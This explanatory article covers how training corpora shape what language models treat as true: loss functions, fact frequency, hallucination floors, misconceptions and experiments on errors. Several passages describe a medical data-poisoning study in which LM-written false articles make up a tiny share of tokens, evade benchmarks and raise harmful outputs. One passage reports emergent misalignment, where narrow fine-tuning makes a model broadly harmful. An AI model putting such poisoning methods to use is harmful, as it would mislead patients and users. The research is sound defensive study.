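# Training data and truth in language models: what choosing the sources can and cannot settle

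## What a language model learns from text, and what "true" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the beginning of a document or a user's question, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and it builds an answer by picking one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights using text that people wrote, such as web pages, academic papers, computer code and encyclopaedias.

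Some training text is wrong, some was right when it was written but is now out of date, and some is accurate sentence by sentence but one-sided in what it leaves out. Models repeat some of these flaws. Developers can choose, weight or rewrite the sources. Whether that can settle what a model treats as true depends on how training turns text into answers and on what "true" means, and people who build these systems often don't say what they mean by it.

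### From corpus to answer

A language model's corpus is all the text its developer trains it on. Most companies keep theirs secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into the institute's models of that name. The corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%, or about one token for every 1,800 of general web text. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, non-English pages, duplicates and other unwanted material, which left 9.7 billion for the final selection.

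Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The process doesn't mark which passages are true. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing documents but not especially likely to answer questions.

Post-training follows pretraining and uses chosen examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. For Olmo 3 it included example conversations, pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts, for example by checking a mathematical answer, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via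 Task Complexity* (2026). That is less than 1% of the pretraining figure, but post-training can still have a large effect on answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that base models may replicate factual errors from their corpora and that post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Retrieval means searching for documents when the model answers and adding them to the text it continues. The model's weights don't change. A model with retrieval can therefore give a correct answer that appears nowhere in its training corpus, or repeat a mistake from a web page posted that morning.

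### The pretraining objective

The quantity that pretraining lowers has a short definition. For each token in the corpus, take the probability q that the model gave to it, given the text before it, and compute −ln q. The average over all N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln q(token | text before it)

A token that the model thought certain adds nothing to the sum. One that it thought nearly impossible adds a great deal.

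The same opening words can lead to different continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", after which a corpus may contain "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each with its own frequency. Write p for these frequencies in the corpus and q for the model's probabilities. The loss then splits in two:

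loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how varied the continuations are. It depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between frequencies and predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every context. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss when it reproduces the corpus's conditional frequencies, and the formula has no term for whether a continuation is true.

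An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 statements answering some question, that 700 of them give answer A and 300 give answer B, and that the text before the answer is the same each time. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss on these statements is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), and so q = 0.7. Other predictions do worse (the unit, the nat, goes with natural logarithms):

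| Probability of A | Probability of B | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | infinite |

If A is the true answer, a model that is certain of A has the worst loss in the table, because 300 statements contradict it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of loss as a coverage metric, meaning that a low loss requires the model to cover as much of the reference distribution as it can. The minority answer is part of that distribution. The numbers in the table would be the same if B were the true answer.

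The prediction still has to be turned into an answer. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, the same model can be used to predict text or to generate it, and the two uses have different aims. One way to generate an answer is to sample, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities. The invented model then gives B three times in ten. Greedy decoding, which *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) defines as selecting the most probable token, gives A every time. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding leaves the weights unchanged, but it removes all the errors on this question if A is true and all the correct answers if B is true.

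Real models only approximate this picture. Kalai and colleagues observe that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data, and Thrampoulidis notes that a model with finite weights always gives some probability to continuations that never occur. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, may also distort frequencies. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analyze transformer-based recommender systems theoretically and show that small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate differences in what users see. Their result concerns shopping and streaming, and how far it applies to factual questions is still unknown.

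Post-training also changes the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it was less well calibrated. So the 0.7 and 0.3 describe the target of pretraining, and a finished chatbot may answer either A or B far more often than those figures suggest.

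The prediction also depends on the prompt. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 invented statements appear on the websites of public agencies, where 570 give A and 30 give B, and the other 400 appear in forum posts, where 130 give A and 270 give B. The totals are still 700 for A and 300 for B. A model that can tell the two settings apart minimises its average loss by giving A a probability of 0.95 after text that reads like an agency's page and about 0.33 after text that reads like a forum post. This lowers the loss from 0.61 to 0.37 nats, so training tends to teach the model the difference. With greedy decoding, the model then answers A to a user who writes like an official and B to one who writes like a forum member, and both answers are faithful to the corpus because each is the more common one in its setting.

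### The world, the corpus, the model and its answers

Discussions of truth in language models can easily confuse four things: the facts, the claims in the training corpus, the model's internal representations, and its output. For example, nineteenth-century physicists held that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. No such medium exists, but a corpus with old and new books contains both the claim and its denial. It also contains sentences that nobody asserts, such as dialogue in a novel or a false claim that an author quotes in order to refute it, and the training objective counts their words like any others.

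It is harder to tell what a model represents internally. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using truth probes, which are simple classifiers that use a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, to sort true statements from false ones. They trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Then they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras.

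A prompt describing the character made the model adopt the identity in every check, but the probes registered little change. Further training on 300 in-character questions and answers raised the score by only 0.05 for falsehoods the character would have believed. When the experimenters inserted such a claim as the model's own answer and then asked whether it was sure, the model stood by it 14.2% of the time. So a model can say, as Darwin, that the aether exists while its internal state hardly changes.

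Training had a deeper effect in the same experiments' emergent misalignment condition, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. False claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the probe's scale, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time.

These numbers need careful interpretation. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand, and they acknowledge that their probes may track something related, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear. This matters for questions about training data because a probe that tracks how often people write a claim only measures the corpus again, and can't show that the model separates true claims from popular ones. It seems safer to test behaviour as well. In a testable sense, a model treats a claim as true if it gives the claim under differently worded prompts, keeps to it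 when a user objects, and reasons from it when another question depends on it.

### Two senses of "fix"

To "fix" what a model treats as true can mean to determine it or to repair what is wrong with it, and a developer can do the first without the second. Suppose the developer deletes the 300 of the 1,000 invented statements that give B. The best prediction is now A with probability 1, so the developer has determined the model's answer about as firmly as pretraining allows. Whether this repaired anything depends on whether A is true, which the developer cannot learn from the counts of 700 and 300. That knowledge has to come from another source, such as an experiment, an archive, an expert, or a decision about whom to trust. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, promised both to determine and to repair what a model treats as true when he announced a plan to rewrite the corpus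 before training on it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should still produce certain falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors. Their standard example is a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from the person's name. If the date is missing from the corpus, a model that has learned what birthday sentences look like will tend to supply a plausible date anyway. They add that such errors are not inevitable for every system. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise say "I don't know", but it would no longer match the distribution of its training text.

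### Correspondence, coherence and consensus

Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a statement true, and a developer who tries to correct a corpus relies on one of them, usually without saying which.

On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches how things are. The claim that light travels through an aether was false in 1850, no matter how many physicists accepted it, and the number of texts that repeat a claim is at most evidence about whether it is true. In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue that language models cannot apply this standard because they have nothing outside their data to check a claim against. In their example, a model trained only on European texts from before 1500 would place the Earth at the centre of the universe. They were writing about InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and their argument now needs some qualification.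 The kind of reinforcement learning used for Olmo 3 scores answers with software that can check a calculation or run a program, so the test does not depend on how often people wrote something. Such software rarely exists for claims about medicine or history, and retrieval mostly gives the model more text.

The coherence theory holds that a statement is true if it fits into a wider system of accepted statements. Text is more useful for judging truth in this sense, because a corpus contains many connected claims and a false one may contradict many others. But a whole system can be consistent and still be wrong. Earth-centred astronomy was detailed, and its parts supported one another, so a reader who had only its textbooks would have had little reason to reject any part of it.

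According to the consensus theory, what is true is what people agree on, or what the relevant people agree on. Of the three accounts, this is the nearest to what pretraining does, and Munn and colleagues criticise language models for reproducing what is said most often. They quote a warning that algorithms that look for truth by comparing sources may "simply find consensus amongst sources as opposed to the truth". The resemblance is loose, however, because how often a statement appears in a corpus is not a count of the people who agree with it, and it is hard to say whose agreement should form the majority. The pretraining objective also does not settle disagreements. In the invented example, B stays at 0.3, and only greedy decoding or later training reduces the disagreement to one answer.

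In machine learning, "ground truth" means the reference answers against which developers measure a model. The term assumes that truth is correspondence. Munn and colleagues say ground truth is usually understood as a set of facts drawn directly from objective observation, so that a model is more truthful the closer it comes to them. They also insist that people make these reference answers, by deciding what to record, how to frame the problem and what counts as a good solution. For InstructGPT, 40 English-speaking workers judged which responses were best, partly for truthfulness, and they disagreed significantly. An accuracy score measures how often a model agrees with the reference answers. If the question is the chemical symbol for gold, a model that matches the reference answer is also right about the world, but on a disputed question in medicine or history, the reference answer may be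 only the majority view of the people who wrote it.

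## How often a claim appears in the corpus

In the invented example with 700 statements for answer A and 300 for answer B, the model learned both answers and their proportions. Real models don't learn many facts this well. If only a few documents mention a fact, training may leave almost no trace of it in the weights, and the model gives an answer that only sounds right. The number of documents that make a claim therefore affects whether a model can recall it at all. Where documents disagree, the claim's corpus share also matters. Corpus share is the fraction of statements answering a question that give a particular answer.

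### Repetition and recall

A single sentence such as "Dante was born in Florence" changes the weights only slightly, and later training on unrelated text can partly undo the change. If hundreds of documents state the same fact in different words, the small changes add up, and the model can answer a question about Dante's birthplace even if the wording is new. (Repetition inside a prompt is a separate matter, because it leaves the weights unchanged.)

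Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much repetition matters. They took factual questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and searched public training corpora for relevant documents, meaning those that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante whose answer is Florence, a relevant document would mention both names. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Model size also mattered, since on questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as a version of BLOOM with 560 million weights.

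People who answered Natural Questions with the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. In a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus called C4, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions, 100 from each frequency band, and trained the model again. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. Accuracy fell a great deal on questions that had had many relevant documents, but little on those that had had few, because the original model already did poorly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but a general decline wouldn't easily explain why the loss was largest where the most documents had been deleted.

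The document count is rough. When the team checked 300 documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. The count also leaves out documents that give a wrong answer, so it can show the effect of exposure to the right answer but not what a model learns when 700 documents contradict 300 others. Testing that requires experiments with deliberately contradictory corpora.

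Repetition can also teach a model an association in place of a fact. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, studied 32 models of the BERT type, an older design that fills in a blank in a sentence. Given "Barack Obama was born in" and a blank, such a model might pick the place that most often appears near Obama's name and ignore the word "born". Retraining all these models on altered text would have been impractical, so the team estimated the effect from existing models with a formula from causal statistics:

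P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here Y is the event that the model picks a certain word, and do(X) means intervening to make that word the one that appears most often with the subject in the corpus, or to prevent it from being so. The sum runs over the values z of other factors that could distort the comparison, such as how often the two words appear together. The team compared the word that appears most often with each subject to the word that appears second most often. For instance, the web browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They also changed the meaning of sentences while keeping the names, and found that one model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

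For the standard BERT model, being the word that appeared most often with the subject raised a word's chance of selection by 18.5 percentage points. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, the effect was about 58 points for capital cities and 2 points for places of birth. In a version of RoBERTa, a related model, that Elazar and colleagues trained, it was 5.8 points, and how often a word appeared with a particular phrasing had a larger effect. All these estimates assume that the team accounted for every factor that affects both the corpus counts and the predictions, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

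Both studies used models that are now old, but newer work on open corpora finds the same link between frequency and recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through six stages of pretraining and found that fact frequency strongly predicted recall across languages. The model learned many of the frequent facts early. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small open model, against its training corpus, FineWeb-Edu. The model's accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answer appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answer appeared in 1 to 5.

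The name a text uses for something also matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often the training corpus of the open model Pythia-12B mentions a thing under any name and how often it uses each particular name. Accuracy tended to be higher when either count was higher, and the count across all names was the better predictor. So a model can answer a question about a city correctly when the question uses the city's usual name, but get it wrong when the question uses a rarer one.

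Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for scholarly references, checked over 8,900 of the results with automated software, and found that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve:

recall quality = S(a + b · log(model size) + c · log(topic frequency))

The numbers a, b and c come from fitting the curve to the data. Size and frequency alone explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within single families. The team suggests that a network stores many concepts in overlapping form, so each one is a signal against background noise. Frequent mention strengthens the signal, and a larger network has less noise. If the formula is right, a larger model can make up for a topic being rarer, but extra mentions help little when a topic is almost absent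 or already well known.

This casts some doubt on the best-known forecast by Kandpal and colleagues. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, then extended a straight line through the results to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people. They estimated at least one quadrillion weights (the figure is one quadrillion in the paper's introduction and more than one quintillion later on). A straight line fitted to part of an S-shaped curve can be badly wrong when extended that far. Their comparison of corpora has held up better. They ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding another large web corpus therefore mostly adds text about subjects that the first one already covered well.

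Retrieval helps more with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues put a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer into the prompt, accuracy rose most on questions about facts that seldom appeared in the training data. But in *NanoKnow*, even a model with documents to read was somewhat more accurate when the answer was more frequent in its training data.

### Facts that appear only once

The rarest facts appear in a single document or in none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proves that such facts set a minimum error rate for a base model. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

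The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it.

Suppose that a corpus contains N statements about birthdays, each drawn independently from everything that people write on the subject. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the probability that the next such statement will concern a person whose birthday the corpus doesn't contain. If one of the N statements is removed, that person's birthday is missing from the rest only if the removed statement was its sole mention. The fraction of statements that are sole mentions, called the singleton rate, is therefore a good estimate of this probability.

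A base model that matches its training text produces new birthdays at that rate, but it has no information about the dates. Only one of 365 possible dates is correct for each unseen person, so almost every date it gives is wrong.

The errors are mainly about people the corpus doesn't cover. A model may well remember a birthday it has seen once. Birthdays that appear only once matter in the proof because their number indicates how much is missing from the corpus.

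Kalai and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and conclude that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections from that figure:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of plausible wrong answers, here 364, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million birthday statements and perfect calibration, the floor is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million statements, the floor is about 8% because the correction for sample size is much larger. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model can get close to the floor, erring on at most about 20.1% of birthdays with 100 million statements.

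The singleton rate is a share of statements, and it can be far smaller than the share of people with a single mention. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's birthdays appear ten times each, one person in five has a single mention. But only 20 of the 820 statements are sole mentions, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. The theorem weights errors in the same way, so errors about frequently discussed people count for more.

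The later proof compares writing with checking. Any language model can serve as a checker if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test that is half true statements and half random plausible errors, and show that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a checker on this test. A checker has no way to tell true dates from false ones for unseen birthdays, so it is wrong about half the time. Doubling that rate means the model gets nearly all of these birthdays wrong when it writes them.

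The term δ is the gap between how much probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often such statements occur in real text. If the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the training loss, so pretraining tends to shrink it. Post-training can widen it again, which is one way a finished chatbot's error rate can fall below the floor.

These errors arise from missing information, so correcting the corpus doesn't remove them. A developer could check all 100 million statements and correct every mistake without changing how many appear only once. Duplicating every document would bring the singleton rate to zero, but it would add no information and would break the assumption that the statements are independent.

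Kalai and colleagues also make the unrealistic assumptions that the world doesn't change, each fact has one fixed wording, and questions follow the same distribution as the training text. They expect more errors when most of these assumptions fail. Patterns in the facts can reduce errors, since a model can guess the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that one version of the original bound gives no useful limit when the corpus is large compared with the number of unseen candidate statements. Adding the assumption that all unseen statements are equally probable on average fixes this.

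The floor varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what for lunch describe something that appears nowhere else, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it writes about. Scholarly references usually appear more often, since even a paper that nobody cites tends to be listed on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. The proof therefore gives no reason why a model must invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that models do so partly because they have limited room to store them. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recalled references better, which fits this suggestion. A developer can reduce invented references by using a bigger model or adding text about neglected subjects, but neither can supply a birthday that nobody wrote down.

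### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Errors about rare facts come from too little text about them. An imitative falsehood, by contrast, is a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. For instance, many people have written that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model can learn this claim just as it learns Dante's birthplace.

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the term "imitative falsehood" along with TruthfulQA, a set of test questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. In their 2021 results, larger models did worse on these questions, although larger models have also been found to recall more facts. The explanation for both results is that a larger model reproduces its corpus more closely, and on these questions the corpus often contains the misconception.

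The 2021 result may not hold for current chatbots. The models Lin and colleagues tested predate ChatGPT, and post-training now reduces common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA questions have also been public for years, so newer corpora may contain them along with the correct answers. A high score today could come from a better corpus, from post-training or from training on the test questions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

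Checking the corpus is more useful for misconceptions than for birthdays. If a developer finds the statements that repeat a misconception and removes or corrects them, the model is less likely to repeat it. However, it is hard to know which statements are misconceptions and to find enough of them to change their share of the corpus.

### A small part of the corpus, a large part of a topic

A claim's share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to its share of the documents on its topic. A corpus of 100 billion tokens might contain 500 accurate documents about an uncommon drug, each 600 tokens long. If someone added 1,500 false articles of the same length, they would make up 0.0009% of the corpus, which a developer would hardly notice, but 75% of the documents about the drug. If the false articles were instead about high blood pressure, and the corpus already had 500,000 accurate documents on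 that topic, they would make up 0.3% of the documents about it.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such additions. They used the Pile, a public corpus that developers have often trained on, and had a language model write 5,000 false medical articles for each chosen term. They then trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was trained on only the ordinary corpus. For six others, false articles on general medicine, medications or neurosurgery replaced 0.5% or 1.0% of the training tokens. The team also trained models with 4 billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens and ran separate experiments on vaccines.

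The team measured harm by giving the models openings to continue, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and having people review hundreds of the resulting passages. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where researchers worked on the study, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. In the longer training run, 0.001% would be about a million tokens, or some 1,750 average-length articles. "Significantly" means the risk rose by more than chance would explain, but most passages could still have been harmless.

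Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. Alber and colleagues ran their models on several medical benchmarks, including 1,273 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and 4,183 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. One likely reason is that the questions cover many subjects. If only 1% of MedQA's questions touched the poisoned subjects, a model that got them all wrong would lose at most one percentage point. Multiple-choice questions also don't show what a model writes without a list of answers to choose from.

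These models were small, and Olmo 3's corpus is more than 50 times as large as the one used in the longest of these runs. The test measured how models continue text, not how a finished chatbot answers a patient, and post-training might remove some of the harm. The published percentages are shares of all training tokens, so they don't show what share of the text on a topic had to come from the false articles before the models repeated their claims. That share must have varied, because terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are common in the Pile, while the names of particular medications are among the rarest.

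Choosing well-moderated sources would make such an attack harder. The team sorted the parts of the Pile by whether outsiders could plant text in them. They classed the PubMed collections of medical papers, which supply most of the corpus's medical terms, as stable, and Common Crawl as vulnerable. Stable sources are hard to tamper with but not necessarily accurate. Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, also counts as stable, although the team notes that its medical information may be outdated.

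The team's own defence breaks a model's answer into simple claims and looks for each one in a database of 416,302 medical relationships. It caught errors that the benchmarks could not detect. But software built the database from PubMed papers and abstracts, so the check is also limited by the accuracy of the medical literature and of the software that read it.

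## Whether training favours true claims over false ones

The pretraining loss has no term for truth, but models trained on contradictory text often give the correct answer. This raises the question of whether training favours correct answers beyond their share of the corpus.

Training could favour true claims because of the way people make mistakes. Scattered errors, such as typing slips in dates, differ from one document to the next and follow no rule that a model could learn. But a model can learn a coherent error as a rule, because the mistake is the same throughout, as when a hundred authors copy a wrong conversion factor from one table.

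The training loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. Up to a constant factor, this is also the number of bits an efficient code needs to store the token, so a model that predicts a corpus well could also compress it well. One short rule covers all the correct answers to a type of sum, while scattered errors must each be stored separately. If training favours whatever compresses best, it should favour correct answers over scattered errors, but not over errors that follow a consistent rule, because a wrong rule can be as short as the right one.

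### A test with mathematics problems

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested whether training favours true claims over false ones in mathematics, where software can verify every answer. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main models are tiny by current standards, with 3.5 million to 86 million weights.

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems. Each appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct simplification of 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. In the corpus with scattered errors, the wrong solution has a plausible slip at one step and might end in 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, every wrong solution to this type of problem uses the same false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, which here gives 2x + 5. The wording of the problem does not indicate which solution will follow.

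Krestnikov then measured how much probability a trained model gives to the correct answer, compared with all the wrong answers that the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

Half of the solutions to each problem are correct, so a model that only matched frequencies would be correct 50% of the time. A reliably higher rate would indicate a pull towards the correct answer.

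With scattered errors, the model with 86 million weights gave the correct answer the higher probability on 59.0% of problems, averaged over four training runs. With coherent errors, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50% to the length of the answers rather than to a slight pull towards the false rule. The wrong solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter answers tend to keep more probability because an imperfect model loses a little at each character to strings that never occur. On problems where both answers had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

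A second corpus, in which each problem appears only once with either a right or a wrong solution, gave nearly the same result for the largest model. The share was 59.4% against scattered errors and 50.1% against coherent ones. In these experiments, then, training favours correct solutions by only about nine percentage points when the errors are scattered, and not at all when they follow one rule.

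### Why comparing answers in pairs exaggerates the effect

Researchers often test such preferences by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer or to one wrong answer. The first version of Krestnikov's paper used this test and got much more impressive results. The table shows both measures for the main corpus with scattered errors.

| Weights in the model | Correct answer's share | Pairs in which the correct answer is more probable |
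|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 72% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87% |

The pairwise test is misleading because scattered errors divide their probability among many wrong answers. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over n wrong answers. It has no preference for the truth, but compared with any single wrong answer, the correct one holds

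0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/n) = n/(n + 1)

of the probability. With ten wrong answers, that is 91%, and the correct answer wins every pair.

Another of Krestnikov's experiments shows the same problem. The corpus used between one and ten false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. As the number of rules increased from one to ten, the smallest model's success in pairwise tests rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but the share of probability it gave to the correct answer fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. All of the apparent improvement came from splitting the remaining probability among more wrong answers.

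The smaller models in the table have low shares for a different reason. They hadn't learned the mathematics well enough to put most of their probability on the right string. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, the share should be 100%, but the smallest model had 64.1% and the largest 99.7%. The smaller models could therefore have a small pull towards the truth that this measure doesn't show.

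Dividing probability among several wrong answers helps the correct answer to be chosen under greedy decoding. With this method, the models with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of the problems when trained with scattered errors and 35.5% when trained with coherent errors. A user would notice that difference even if it came entirely from how the wrong answers split their probability.

### Frequency and predictable mistakes

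A coherent error can persist through training without being more common than the truth, and when it is more common, the model usually gives it the higher probability. After training on a 40/60 mix of correct and false solutions, the smallest model gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and with a 20/80 mix it did so in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. The figures don't mean that training amplified the majority, because a model that matched either mix perfectly would rank the false answer first in every pair.

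Scattered errors do less damage than their frequency would suggest, even when they are in the majority. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million weights on a corpus with four different wrong solutions for every correct one. If the models had matched the frequencies in the corpus, the correct answer would have had a share of 20%. Its actual share was 36.1%, or 31.4% when all the answers had the same length. These figures come from only two training runs.

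Real mistakes often fall between the two extremes, varying in ways that a reader could partly predict. Krestnikov studied this with multiplication problems whose wrong answers add an offset to the true product. The last digit of one number in the problem determines which of ten fixed offsets is added. A model that learns this rule can predict which wrong answer would appear in the corpus. In harder versions, the offset depends on the sum of two or three last digits, or on a calculation that no model in the experiment learned.

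For this test, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, and measured them on problems that they hadn't seen:

| How the corpus chooses its wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By two or three digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
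| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer keeps its advantage unless the models can predict the error. It loses that advantage in the one-digit version even though there are up to ten different kinds of mistake, so variety in the errors isn't enough to preserve it.

In the model with 474 million weights, the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selects, so it would be too strong to say that the models came to favour the false answers. The correct answer's share fell below 50% because the model also gave probability to the other wrong answers, and it may simply have been less confident about the multiplication. The experiment can't separate lower confidence from a shift towards the false answers, partly because the random and one-digit corpora contained different problems.

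A separate experiment by Krestnikov produced an exception to the main finding. It used consistent false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. The simplest rule should have behaved like any other coherent error, but the correct answer's share against it was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. The more complicated rules gave 51% to 53% in the largest model. Nobody has explained which property put the simplest rule at a disadvantage.

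Partly because of the same experiment, Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper: that the pull towards the truth grows steadily as the false system takes longer to describe, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the effect appears at every model size. The paper now presents compression only as a possible interpretation of the results, since the experiments don't measure it directly.

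It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary text. In one experiment on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov always replaced a given name with the same false one. The models assigned the original paragraph a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they didn't favour the truth over this coherent falsehood either. The version with random replacements has too many possible wrong answers for a fair test. The largest model in the study is less than one-fiftieth the size of BLOOM-176B, and no other group appears to have repeated the work. The finding about coherent errors is the better supported of the two, because it held in nearly every setting Krestnikov tried.

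### How a model can represent truth without labels

Probes can find differences in how a model represents true and false statements, which is surprising if training favours true claims at most weakly. There are two related explanations, neither of which requires anyone to label statements as true. Both start from the fact that a model can lower its loss by identifying the kind of text it is processing.

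*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes the persona hypothesis. Sources that tend to be right may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model can learn to treat them as one group, or persona. When a new text looks like that group's work, the model continues it as that group would, even on an unfamiliar subject.

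To test this, Joshi and colleagues further trained Alpaca, an early open chatbot from Stanford, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions, and asked it 164 other questions from the same set. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers instead lowered the automated score to 10%. The test questions concerned different facts, so the model couldn't have learned their answers from the training examples. If the hypothesis is right, the training moved the model towards a truthful persona that it had already learned.

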